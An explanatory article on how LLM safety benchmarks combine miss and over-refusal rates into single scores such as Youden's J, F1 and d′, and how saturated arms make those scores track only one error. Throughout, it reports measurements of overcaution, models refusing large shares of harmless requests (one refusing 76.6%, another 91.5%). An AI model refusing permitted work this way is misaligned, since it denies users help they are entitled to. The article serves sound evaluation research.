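# Two-sided safety scores that come to measure only one kind of error

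## The two error rates and the scores that combine them

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm. A model can err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Safety researchers measure both errors by sending a model harmful and harmless prompts and counting its refusals. Many then combine the two counts into a single score to rank models or compare versions of the same model.

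Such a score can fall even when the model refuses as many harmful requests as before. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models requests for help with protein design, some about ordinary human proteins and some about toxins or dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 4.7 both refused every request in the dangerous group. A perfect model would get a combined score of 1, but Opus 4.5 got 0.671 and Opus 4.7 got 0.234. The whole drop came from the harmless requests, of which Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

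The arithmetic is correct, and the drop reflects a real change for the worse. But Opus 4.7 had not become worse at recognising dangerous requests, though someone who saw only the two scores might well conclude that it had.

### The two-by-two table

Every prompt in a refusal test is either harmful or harmless, and the model either refuses it or answers it. Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, and a model produces these counts:

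| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 180 (correct refusals) | 60 (over-refusals) |
| Model answers | 20 (misses) | 240 (correct answers) |
| Total | 200 | 300 |

The names of the rates come from medicine, where doctors use the same table for diagnostic tests, with "diseased" in place of "harmful" and "positive result" in place of "refuses". **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, here 180/200 = 0.90. The **miss rate** is the remaining 0.10. **Specificity** is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, here 240/300 = 0.80, which leaves an **over-refusal rate** of 0.20. Sensitivity determines the miss rate and specificity determines the over-refusal rate, so the table gives only two independent rates, one from each column, or arm, of the test.

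The table also applies to a detector, such as a program that scans conversations for signs of misuse. Flagging a case corresponds to refusing it, and a false alarm corresponds to an over-refusal.

To fill in the table, someone has to decide which prompts are harmful, and for many requests reasonable people differ. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests about software vulnerabilities, some of which asked for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a bug is real. Three security experts graded each of these proof-of-concept requests from 1 to 4 by how close a correct answer would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted grades 3 and 4 as risky, and also reported results with the line drawn elsewhere. Any two experts' grades for a request fell on the same side of the main line 82.4% of the time. That is decent agreement,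 but a fair number of prompts could have landed in the other column.

The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. In *RefusalBench*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial, hedged help on 64.3% of the prompts in the dangerous group. The strict count that Weidener and colleagues used for their headline results treats all of these responses as answers. Counting them as refusals would raise the model's sensitivity from 17.0% to about 81% without any change in its output.

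### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

The usual way of combining the two rates is more than seventy years old. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate medical tests that were only partly successful, and to decide whether two of them really differed. He had in mind researchers who keep modifying a test and need to find out as early as possible whether a modification has helped. A company comparing successive versions of a model is in much the same position. His index, which statisticians now call Youden's J, is

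J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

For the model in the table, J = 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. J also equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, here 1 − (0.10 + 0.20), which is how *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* presents Youden's proposal. It can also be written as sensitivity minus the over-refusal rate, here 0.90 − 0.20, which is the difference between the rates at which the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts.

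A perfect model has J = 1. A model that refuses both kinds of prompt at the same rate has J = 0, because its refusals carry no information about which kind of prompt it received. J is negative for a model that refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two rates, (sensitivity + specificity)/2. Since sensitivity and specificity add up to J + 1, it follows that

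balanced accuracy = (J + 1)/2.

The model in the table gets (0.70 + 1)/2 = 0.85. A useless model gets 0.5 on this scale instead of 0, and gaps between models are half as wide as in J. The two scores always put models in the same order, so any problem with one also affects the other. J also has other names. Saebo and colleagues' main metric, "refusal quality", is the rate of correct compliance plus the rate of correct refusal minus one, which is the same as J.

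Why did evaluators want a score like this? Consider a model that refuses everything. On a test made up only of harmful prompts it is perfect. On a two-sided test its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and its J is 0. A model that answers everything gets 0 as well, with the two rates swapped. So does a model that ignores the prompt and refuses at random: if it refuses a share r of all prompts, its sensitivity is r, its specificity is 1 − r, and J is 0 whatever r may be. A model cannot earn a good J by being cautious across the board, or lax across the board. (Researchers have made the same case for using J to choose the automated judges that grade safety tests.)

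Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all the prompts in *RefusalBench*, more than any other model, so a ranking by refusals alone would put it first for safety. But it refused 95.3% of the dangerous prompts and 91.5% of the harmless ones, so its J was 0.038.

A second advantage of J is that the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts does not affect it. That ratio does affect plain accuracy, the share of all prompts that a model handles correctly. The model that refuses everything would have an accuracy of 0.40 on the test in the table, where 200 of the 500 prompts are harmful. On a test with 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, its accuracy would be 0.90, though its behaviour is the same. Its J is 0 on both tests, because each rate comes from one column and does not depend on the size of the other. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) illustrated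 the point with 500,000 simulated two-by-two tables in which the prevalence of a disease, the share of people who have it, ranged from 1% to 99%. Sensitivity and specificity did not depend on prevalence.

The chance that a patient who tests positive has the condition depends heavily on how common the condition is. Silveira and colleagues give the example of an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%, for a J of 0.98. In a population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, only about 14% of those who test positive are infected. A high J therefore doesn't establish what share of a system's refusals or alarms will be justified in use.

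Three years before Youden's paper, Berkson (1947), in *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test*, argued that anyone judging a test that sorts people into two groups needs two numbers "rather than a single index", one for the cases it correctly picks out and one for its false positives. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* points out that a test with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 has a J of 0.6, and so does a test with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9. If these were models refusing harmful requests, the second would help with three times as many harmful requests as the first, despite having the same J.

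J also gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of over-refusals. According to Silveira and colleagues, Youden knew that the two errors have different consequences. He observed that false negatives are especially serious when a delay in treatment changes the course of a disease, and that false positives can use up resources meant for people who are really ill. Which error matters more is a clinical question that can't be settled with the formula.

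### Two-sided tests in AI safety

In AI safety, tests measured both kinds of error before scores combined them into one number. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed *XSTest* to catch models that refused safe questions because of alarming words. They wrote 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A model that complied with every request would get full marks on these, so they also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing as few words as possible, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two prompts wrong.

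An early version of Mistral 7B fully or partly refused only four of the 250 safe prompts. It looked like the best model in the study on those prompts alone, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. GPT-4 did well on both sets. Röttger and colleagues reported the two sets of results side by side without combining them. They said the unsafe prompts served mainly to validate the findings on the safe ones and did not amount to a full safety evaluation.

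Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, did the same thing on a much larger scale. They had a lightly restricted language model write harmful prompts and then rewrite each one into several harmless prompts that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, to which the researchers added 600 toxic ones "to prevent indiscriminate responses". They plotted over-refusal against refusal of toxic prompts for 32 models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order), so the models that refused the most toxic prompts were mostly the ones that refused the most harmless prompts.

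*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For those models, one rate could not stand in for the other. On the *OR-Bench* prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless ones and still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both errors.

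I suspect that much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted.

 

Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmless and toxic prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both of a model's rates. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content in replies to toxic prompts, so a model that answered such a prompt harmlessly made no error. Several of their models also produced almost no unsafe content, which left little variation that could correlate with over-refusal. Neither result supports dropping one of the two rates. If the rates rise together, a high refusal rate on toxic prompts may only mean that the model refuses a lot, and if they are unrelated, one does not predict the other.

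Some evaluators report the two error rates separately. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, does this in *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety. *Fortress* pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Its risk score is a graded version of the miss rate. For each reply to an adversarial prompt, three judge models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains harmful information, and the score is the average share of "yes" answers. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which covers Korean as well as global models, also reports separate risk and over-refusal scores, and it weights the risk questions by the severity of the harm.

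Readers can still focus on one kind of error when a benchmark scores the two separately. Scale AI ranks models by risk alone and puts over-refusal in parentheses. In one list of 26 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first with the lowest risk score, 12.96, but it also had the highest over-refusal score, 21.07%. OpenAI's o3 was close behind on risk, at 16.01, and refused about a third as many harmless prompts.

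Other evaluators do merge the rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* scoreboard tests 26 models on 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts and scores each model by the share of all prompts it handled correctly. Because the two sets are the same size, this score is balanced accuracy. GPT-4-0125-preview has the highest score, 0.92. Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-70b have the lowest, 0.50, the same score a model would get by refusing all 300 prompts.

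A recent paper on a different subject writes the average out in full. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, studied model merging, which combines several specialised versions of a model into one by mixing their internal parameters. They first measured safety as the refusal rate on 749 harmful prompts. Recognising that this ignores over-refusal, they then ran 940 harmless prompts and computed a balanced safety score,

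(R_h + 100 − R_b)/2,

where R_h is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and R_b the percentage of harmless prompts refused. R_h is sensitivity and 100 − R_b is specificity, so this is balanced accuracy in percent.

Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts both affected the ranking of eleven methods for merging versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Across the methods, refusal of harmful prompts ranged from 52.6% to 66.6%, and refusal of harmless prompts from 4.0% to 19.3%. The method with the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts also had the highest on harmless ones, and its balanced score of 73.6 tied for the lowest. Its 19.3% refusal rate on harmless prompts is an average over three runs that differed a great deal, so its exact rank is uncertain.

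*RefusalBench* uses the same formula as Jeong and colleagues, apart from the choice of scale. What a difference in the score means also depends on the models and prompts tested. For the Claude Opus models in *RefusalBench*, one of the two error rates did not vary at all, so differences between their scores reflect only the other rate.

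## What a combined score measures once one rate stops varying

Suppose that every system in a comparison refuses the same share of the harmful prompts, and call that share c. Each system then has

J = c + specificity − 1.

Since c − 1 is the same for all of them, it drops out of any comparison between two systems A and B:

J(A) − J(B) = specificity(A) − specificity(B).

Ranking systems by J is then the same as ranking them by specificity, and any difference in J comes from a difference in specificity. The same is true of balanced accuracy. This holds for any value of c. If every system refused exactly 70% of the harmful prompts, their J scores would still differ only through specificity. In practice, though, the rates mostly agree because they have all reached the 100% limit.

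When c is 1, J equals specificity, so the scores of the two Claude Opus models in *RefusalBench*, 0.671 and 0.234, are the shares of harmless requests they answered. Likewise, if every system answers all the harmless requests, J equals sensitivity.

Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, describes another way to read J, using pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt picked at random. A system sorts a pair correctly if it refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, and it gets the pair backwards if it does the opposite. J is the share of pairs it sorts correctly minus the share it gets backwards. A system that refuses every harmful prompt never gets a pair backwards, and it sorts a pair correctly whenever it answers the harmless prompt, so its J depends only on how often it answers harmless prompts.

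An arm of a test is **saturated** when nearly all the systems score at or near the maximum on it. **One-sided collapse** occurs when differences in a two-sided score come almost entirely from one arm. The system with the higher J still has the lower sum of error rates, but a rise in J is no longer evidence that a system has become better at recognising harmful requests.

### Written weights and effective weights

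Real systems rarely have exactly the same sensitivity. Here are five invented ones that come close:

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sensitivities differ by at most 0.01. If two systems' specificities differ by more than that, the one with the higher specificity must have the higher J. The closest specificities in the table are 0.05 apart, so sensitivity does not affect the order.

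It does have a little influence on the size of the gaps, and there is a standard way to measure how much. The variance of J is its average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of two quantities measures how far they move together. Because J is sensitivity plus specificity minus a constant, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(J) = Cov(sensitivity, J) + Cov(specificity, J).

Dividing each part by Var(J) gives the **effective weight** of that arm, and the two effective weights add up to 1. For the five systems, the mean sensitivity is 0.996, the mean specificity 0.79 and the mean J 0.786. Multiplying each system's distance from the mean sensitivity by its distance from the mean J, and adding up the results, gives 0.00192. The same sum for specificity is 0.08380, and the squared distances of J add up to 0.08572. (Dividing all three sums by five would turn them into covariances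 and a variance, without changing the ratios.) So the effective weights are

sensitivity: 0.00192/0.08572 = 0.022

specificity: 0.08380/0.08572 = 0.978.

The formula for J gives both rates the same weight, but about 98% of the variation in J comes from specificity. The remaining 2%, or 0.00192, overstates the effect of sensitivity. Nearly all of it arises because systems A and C, which miss some harmful prompts, also happen to have an average specificity below that of the whole group. The variation in sensitivity by itself contributes only 0.00012.

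The idea comes from research on psychological testing. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) credits it to Stanley and Wang, who introduced it in 1968 and developed it in a 1970 paper. *Ratings and rankings* studies composite indices such as university league tables and the Human Development Index. An ingredient's influence on such an index depends on its weight, how much it varies and how it correlates with the other ingredients. But designers usually choose the weights to express how important each ingredient is, and readers interpret them that way.

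They give the example of a dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so rates staff by a plain average of their scores for each. If the three scores are uncorrelated and the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for 11% each. Rescaling the scores to have equal variances would fix this case, but not one where teaching and administration scores were correlated, because those two together would then have more than their intended share of influence on the average.

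The same gap between written and effective weights exists in AI safety leaderboards that average many tests. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 language models on 57 safety tasks. Every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on one task, while scores on another ranged from 0 to 1. Both tasks count equally in a model's average safety score, but the first can hardly affect the ranking. Average scores exceeded 0.9 on about a third of the tasks.

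If evaluators rescaled the two arms of a refusal test to have equal variances, a gap of 0.01 in sensitivity among the five invented systems would count about as much as the whole spread in specificity. If each system had faced 100 harmful prompts, that gap would be a single prompt. Rescaling would also change what J means, since J would no longer be 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

### Negative effective weights

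Effective weights can be negative, which Paruolo and colleagues regard as a defect because a share can't be negative. An arm's weight is negative when systems that do better on that arm tend to do worse overall. Refusal tests are prone to this because stricter models often refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones.

A study of safety training provides an example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, worked with six open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They compared the original models with versions that had gone through safety training, including an existing method called R2D and their own method, PreSafe. Every version faced the same 313 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The effective weights below follow from the refusal rates they reported:

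| Six models | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Effective weight of sensitivity | Effective weight of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.0–74.0% | 4.0–16.8% | 1.21 | −0.21 |
| After R2D | 83.7–98.5% | 37.2–71.8% | −0.23 | 1.23 |
| After PreSafe | 92.9–97.1% | 7.0–13.8% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Among the original models, those that refused more harmful prompts had a higher J, even though they also refused somewhat more harmless ones. After R2D, this pattern reversed. The R2D version of Qwen3 8B refused 98.5% of the harmful prompts, more than any other R2D model, but it also refused 71.8% of the harmless ones, and its J of 0.267 was the lowest of the six. The prompts and formula were the same throughout, but differences in J came mainly from the refusal rate on harmful prompts before R2D and from the rate on harmless prompts after it.

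With six models, a single one can change the result substantially. Removing Qwen3 8B would change the effective weight of sensitivity among the R2D models from −0.23 to 0.37. An effective weight describes the group of systems it was calculated from and is a poor guide to any other group.

Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure, the correlation ratio, which is never negative. It is the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if one ingredient were held fixed. For the five invented systems, it is 0.999 for specificity and 0.36 for sensitivity. The sensitivity figure seems far too high for a rate that barely varies, but A and C have a lower average J than the other three systems, almost entirely because of their specificity, so knowing a system's sensitivity helps to predict its J. Because the correlation ratio measures how well a rate predicts the index,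 the effective weight is the better guide for finding a saturated arm, provided that the reader also looks at the range of each rate.

### Opposite errors behind the same score

Two systems can have the same J but make opposite errors, like the textbook's two tests with swapped rates. This weakness is different from collapse, though the two are easy to confuse.

Chen and colleagues' results contain a more extreme pair. The original version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B refused 49.4% of the harmful prompts and 7.8% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.416. The R2D version of Qwen3 4B refused 90.6% and 50.0%, for a J of 0.406. The scores are nearly equal, but almost anyone choosing between the two models would have a preference, because DeepSeek's helped with more than five times as many harmful requests and Qwen's refused more than six times as many harmless ones.

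Two systems with the same J can differ in sensitivity and specificity only when both rates vary across systems. If all the systems have the same sensitivity, any two with the same J must also have the same specificity. Collapse therefore removes the ambiguity for anyone who knows that sensitivity is stuck at 1, because J then equals specificity.

Publishing the two rates next to J is enough to show when systems make opposite errors. When one rate is near 100% for every system, publishing both rates reveals this, but figures between 99% and 100% still don't show which system is best at refusing harmful requests.

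### Other formulas

Many evaluators avoid combining the two rates with a plain average, often because it lets a very good result on one side make up for a bad one on the other. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* gives this reason for using the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b) for two rates a and b. The 2026 paper first converts the over-refusal rate into a compliance rate, so that higher is better on both sides. The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18, while their plain average is 0.5.

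HiveTrace's *Methodology*, which describes a leaderboard for guardrails (programs that screen prompts for harmful content), also uses the harmonic mean of the two rates, so that "the weaker side pulls the score down". It then takes a harmonic mean across related datasets and a geometric mean across groups of datasets. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of language models, multiplies the share of conversations that are safe by the share in which the model engages with the user. The product is meant to represent the share of conversations with neither a refusal nor a harmful reply, but it equals that share only if refusals and harmful replies occur independently. Models in the Llama 2 family got the lowest scores because they refused so much, though *SAGE* notes that frequent refusals may be desirable in an application for children.

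Li and colleagues measure how far a model is from perfection. If x and y are its two scores, each between 0 and 1, their overall score is

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2).

In their leaderboard, x and y are safety and general capability, but the formula works equally well for sensitivity and specificity. They chose it over the plain average because it rewards improving both scores together more than improving one alone.

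Chen and colleagues use F1, a common classifier score that is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of a model's refusals that were correct. Another common score, the Matthews correlation, is the correlation across all prompts between being harmful and being refused.

With sensitivity fixed at 1, every one of these scores depends on the systems' behaviour only through specificity. In the table, s stands for specificity and k for the number of harmless prompts per harmful prompt:

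| Score | Formula when sensitivity is 1 | s = 0.60 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | s | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Product | s | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Minimum of the two rates | s | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean | 2s/(1 + s) | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | √s | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Distance score | 1 − (1 − s)/√2 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| F1, k = 1 | 2/(2 + k(1 − s)) | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1, k = 9 | same | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Matthews, k = 1 | √(s/(1 + k(1 − s))) | 0.65 | 0.95 |
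| Matthews, k = 9 | same | 0.36 | 0.81 |

All of these formulas increase with s, so on a given test they rank the systems in the same order as specificity does. More generally, any score that depends only on the two rates and the mix of prompts becomes a function of one rate when the other rate and the mix are fixed. Weighting the two errors differently doesn't change this, since a constant multiplied by a new weight is still a constant.

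The formulas do behave differently when an arm is close to saturation without having reached it. Take a system with sensitivity 0.99 and specificity 0.80. Suppose that its sensitivity falls to 0.90, so that it misses ten times as many harmful prompts as before. Or suppose instead that its specificity falls by the same 0.09, to 0.71. The scores fall by these amounts:

| Score | Sensitivity falls from 0.99 to 0.90 | Specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.71 |
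|---|---|---|
| J | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Product | 0.072 | 0.089 |
| Geometric mean | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Distance score | 0.017 | 0.064 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.090 |

J responds equally to the two changes. Every other score in the table responds less to the loss of sensitivity, and the minimum doesn't respond at all. The formulas meant to encourage balance do so by giving more weight to whichever rate is lower. If nearly all systems have high sensitivity and lower specificity, misses have little effect on these scores, so they become one-sided sooner than J does.

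A combined score that mostly reflects refusals of harmless requests is a reasonable guide for a developer's effort, since a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones can probably improve more by refusing fewer harmless requests. But the score is poorly suited to detecting when a new version fails to refuse ten times as many harmful requests as the last one.

### F1 as a refusal score

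Another drawback of F1 and the Matthews correlation is that they depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A system with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.60 has an F1 of 0.83 on a test with equal numbers of each. With nine harmless prompts for every harmful one, its F1 is 0.36, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Comparing F1 scores from two refusal tests makes little sense unless the tests have the same mix.

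Chen and colleagues used F1 as a single number for the balance between safety and usability, because the two refusal rates move in opposite directions and are hard to compare across training methods. On their mix of 313 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would have a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 313/813, giving an F1 of 0.556. Two of the original models scored lower, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B at 0.484 and Skywork 7B at 0.448, even though both discriminated between harmful and harmless prompts to some extent. Their J values were 0.30 and 0.24, compared with 0 for the model that refuses everything.

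F1 and J can also rank two models in opposite orders. The R2D version of Qwen3 8B refused 71.8% of the harmless prompts. The original DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B refused 47.1% of the harmful prompts and only 4.4% of the harmless ones. The Qwen model has a slightly higher F1 (0.629 versus 0.611) but a much lower J (0.267 versus 0.427).

Chen and colleagues' main result still holds. PreSafe beat R2D and the original models on F1 for all six models, and it also beat them on J. But the two refusal rates alone would support PreSafe just as strongly, and F1 makes indiscriminate refusal look better than it is.

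### Scores on a log scale

The scores discussed so far all barely change when sensitivity rises from 99% to 99.9%, even though that step cuts the number of misses by 90%. For a company worried about catastrophic misuse, that reduction could matter more than any change in specificity. Two older measures stretch the ends of the scale so that such a step counts for more.

One of them comes from medicine. Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, recommend comparing tests by the odds of a positive result among people who have the disease, divided by the odds among people who don't. In terms of the two rates,

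DOR = [sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity/(1 − specificity)].

The logarithm of the DOR is the sum of one term for sensitivity and one for specificity. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the DOR by about ten. A system that answered 80% of harmless prompts would have to answer 97.6% to get the same increase through specificity.

The other measure, d-prime (written d′), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people detect faint signals. It is

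d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(over-refusal rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. On this scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as a rise in specificity from 80% to 94.6%.

d′ is useful because it separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Under the theory's assumptions, a model with a d′ of 2.4 might refuse 88.5% of harmful prompts and 11.5% of harmless ones. If it became stricter without getting better at telling them apart, it might refuse 99% and 47%. Its J would fall from 0.77 to 0.52 while d′ stayed the same. This is one way a company could bring one of the two rates close to its limit without improving its model's judgement.

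Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used d′ in this way on 13 models. They varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and kept the users' requests the same. System prompts that stressed refusing made every model more prone to refuse than prompts that stressed answering did. The effect on d′ was much smaller, and its direction varied from model to model.

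Like J, both measures can give the same score to tests that make opposite errors. Glas and colleagues warn that two tests with the same DOR can have very different sensitivity and specificity. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and then checked the predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B had nearly the same d′, 3.25 and 3.29. But Claude's predictions were right 95.7% of the time and Llama's 80.0%, because Llama predicted refusal far too often.

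A saturated arm poses a more serious difficulty when it reaches 100%. If a system has no misses, the formula for the DOR requires division by zero and z(1) is infinite. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, describe the usual corrections as arbitrary. The most common one adds 0.5 to each of the four counts in the two-by-two table, so that zero misses become half a miss. The choice of 0.5 has some theoretical basis, since it minimises the bias in the estimated logarithm of an odds ratio, according to MRC CBU's *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*.

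After the correction, a system that refuses all n harmful prompts has a sensitivity term in the log DOR of

ln((n + 0.5)/0.5).

This expression depends only on n, the number of prompts. Its value is about 5.0 for n = 75 and about 7.6 for n = 1,000. On the log DOR scale, that gap is as large as the difference between answering 80% and 98% of harmless prompts, and it exists because one evaluator wrote more prompts than the other. Within a single test, n is the same for every system, so all systems with no misses get the same term, and their scores again differ only because of specificity.

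The highest attainable d′ also depends on the number of prompts. A system that makes no mistakes gets a corrected d′ of 3.57 with 8 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, and about 6.0 with 600 and 250. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten of their models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests but, because of the cost, tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests in total. They repeated each request under many system prompts, which raises the highest attainable d′ without adding new requests. They caution against directly comparing d′ between models tested on different sets.

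In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) used simulations to measure how far such corrections distort d′. He compared adding 0.5 to every count with another common rule, which changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1, moving them inward by 1/(2N) for N trials. Adding 0.5 was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the other rule could err in either direction. Both did worst with observers who said yes to almost everything. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who said yes on 95% of the trials without a signal, the average estimate under the 1/(2N) rule was 0.56 after 100 trials. Such an observer corresponds to a model that refuses nearly every prompt, which is a common reason for a sensitivity close to 1.

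### How much one miss can count

The log scales give a nearly saturated arm more influence, but that influence may rest on very little evidence. Suppose each of the five invented systems had faced 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Systems A and C would then have missed one harmful prompt each, and the others none. With 0.5 added to every count, the effective weight of sensitivity is 0.35 in the log DOR, compared with 0.02 in J. All of that 0.35 depends on two of the 500 replies to harmful prompts, even though the score appears to measure both errors again.

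The two scores also rank the systems differently. J puts C ahead because C has a specificity of 0.80 and B has 0.70. The log DOR puts B ahead because of C's one miss, which may well have been bad luck. If both systems missed 0.5% of such prompts in the long run, each would have a 61% chance of missing none in a sample of 100 and a 30% chance of missing exactly one.

Glas and colleagues' data show how much one error can change the DOR near the top of the scale. In a study of scans for ovarian cancer that had spread to the lining of the abdomen, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) had a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 80% and a DOR of 77. Only 41 of the MRI patients had this kind of spread, and the scans missed two. If they had missed three, the DOR would have been about 50. The 95% confidence interval for the DOR of 77 ran from 18 to 340. Ultrasound had a DOR of 31, with an interval from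 15 to 67, so the evidence that MRI discriminated better was weaker than the two DORs suggest.

The log scales can be useful when the set of harmful prompts is much larger. If each of the five systems had faced 10,000 harmful prompts, a sensitivity of 0.99 would mean 100 misses, and the difference between 100 misses and none would be too large to attribute to chance. The log DOR would then highlight a real difference that J makes look negligible, although the evidence for that difference would come from the extra prompts rather than the scale.

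### The same test with other systems

Whether a score measures only one kind of error depends on which systems are compared. Adding a sixth system to the five, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95, raises the effective weight of sensitivity in J from 0.02 to 0.78. Across all six systems, J now seems to measure mainly misses, but the first five keep the same order, which still follows their specificity exactly. An evaluator who includes one old or badly trained model in a leaderboard could conclude that both the harmful and the benign prompts distinguish between models, when the harmful prompts can't separate any of the models people might use. The effective weights should be calculated from the systems that someone wants to choose between.

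A model's d′ depends equally on the prompts. When Gupta and Tanwisuth recalculated their results on the 28 requests that all 13 models had received, the d′ values changed. System prompts still affected readiness to refuse more than they affected d′, so that finding did not depend on the choice of requests. A report of a model's sensitivity is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

Hautus recommended avoiding most of the corrections by having people rate how sure they were instead of answering yes or no. Ratings collect more information from each trial, because two observers who would both answer yes on every trial with a signal might still differ in confidence. A yes-or-no count of refusals lacks this extra information. If two models both refuse all 75 harmful prompts in a test, any formula applied to those refusals will give both models the same number. To separate the two models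 by their refusals, an evaluator has to find harmful prompts that at least one of them will answer.

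## How the difficulty of the test prompts decides which error shows

Harder harmful prompts tend to lower sensitivity, and harder harmless ones tend to lower specificity, so test designers partly decide which kind of error the combined score reflects.

An invented example shows how much the difficulty of the prompts can matter. Suppose some harmful prompts state their purpose openly and others disguise it, while some harmless prompts sound innocent and others sound alarming. Models P and Q both refuse every openly harmful prompt and answer every innocent-sounding one. P refuses 70% of the disguised harmful prompts and answers 90% of the alarming harmless ones. Q refuses 90% of the disguised prompts and answers 70% of the alarming ones.

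| Test | Sensitivity of P and Q | Specificity of P and Q | J of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of harmful prompts disguised, 90% of harmless prompts alarming | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.73 | 0.88, 0.72 |
| 90% of harmful prompts disguised, 10% of harmless prompts alarming | 0.73, 0.91 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.88 |

On the first test, the models differ by 0.02 in sensitivity and 0.18 in specificity, so the difference in J mostly reflects over-refusals, and P scores higher. On the second test, it mostly reflects misses, and Q scores higher, although neither model has changed. J does not depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, but it does depend on the mix of easy and hard prompts within each group, and that mix differs between the two tests.

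### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers call this the **spectrum effect**. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had disappointed doctors after a promising start. One example was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. Early studies found raised levels in nearly all patients with advanced bowel cancer. The test was much worse at detecting early cancers, which doctors most want to find. Healthy people seldom had raised levels, but people with certain other diseases often did.

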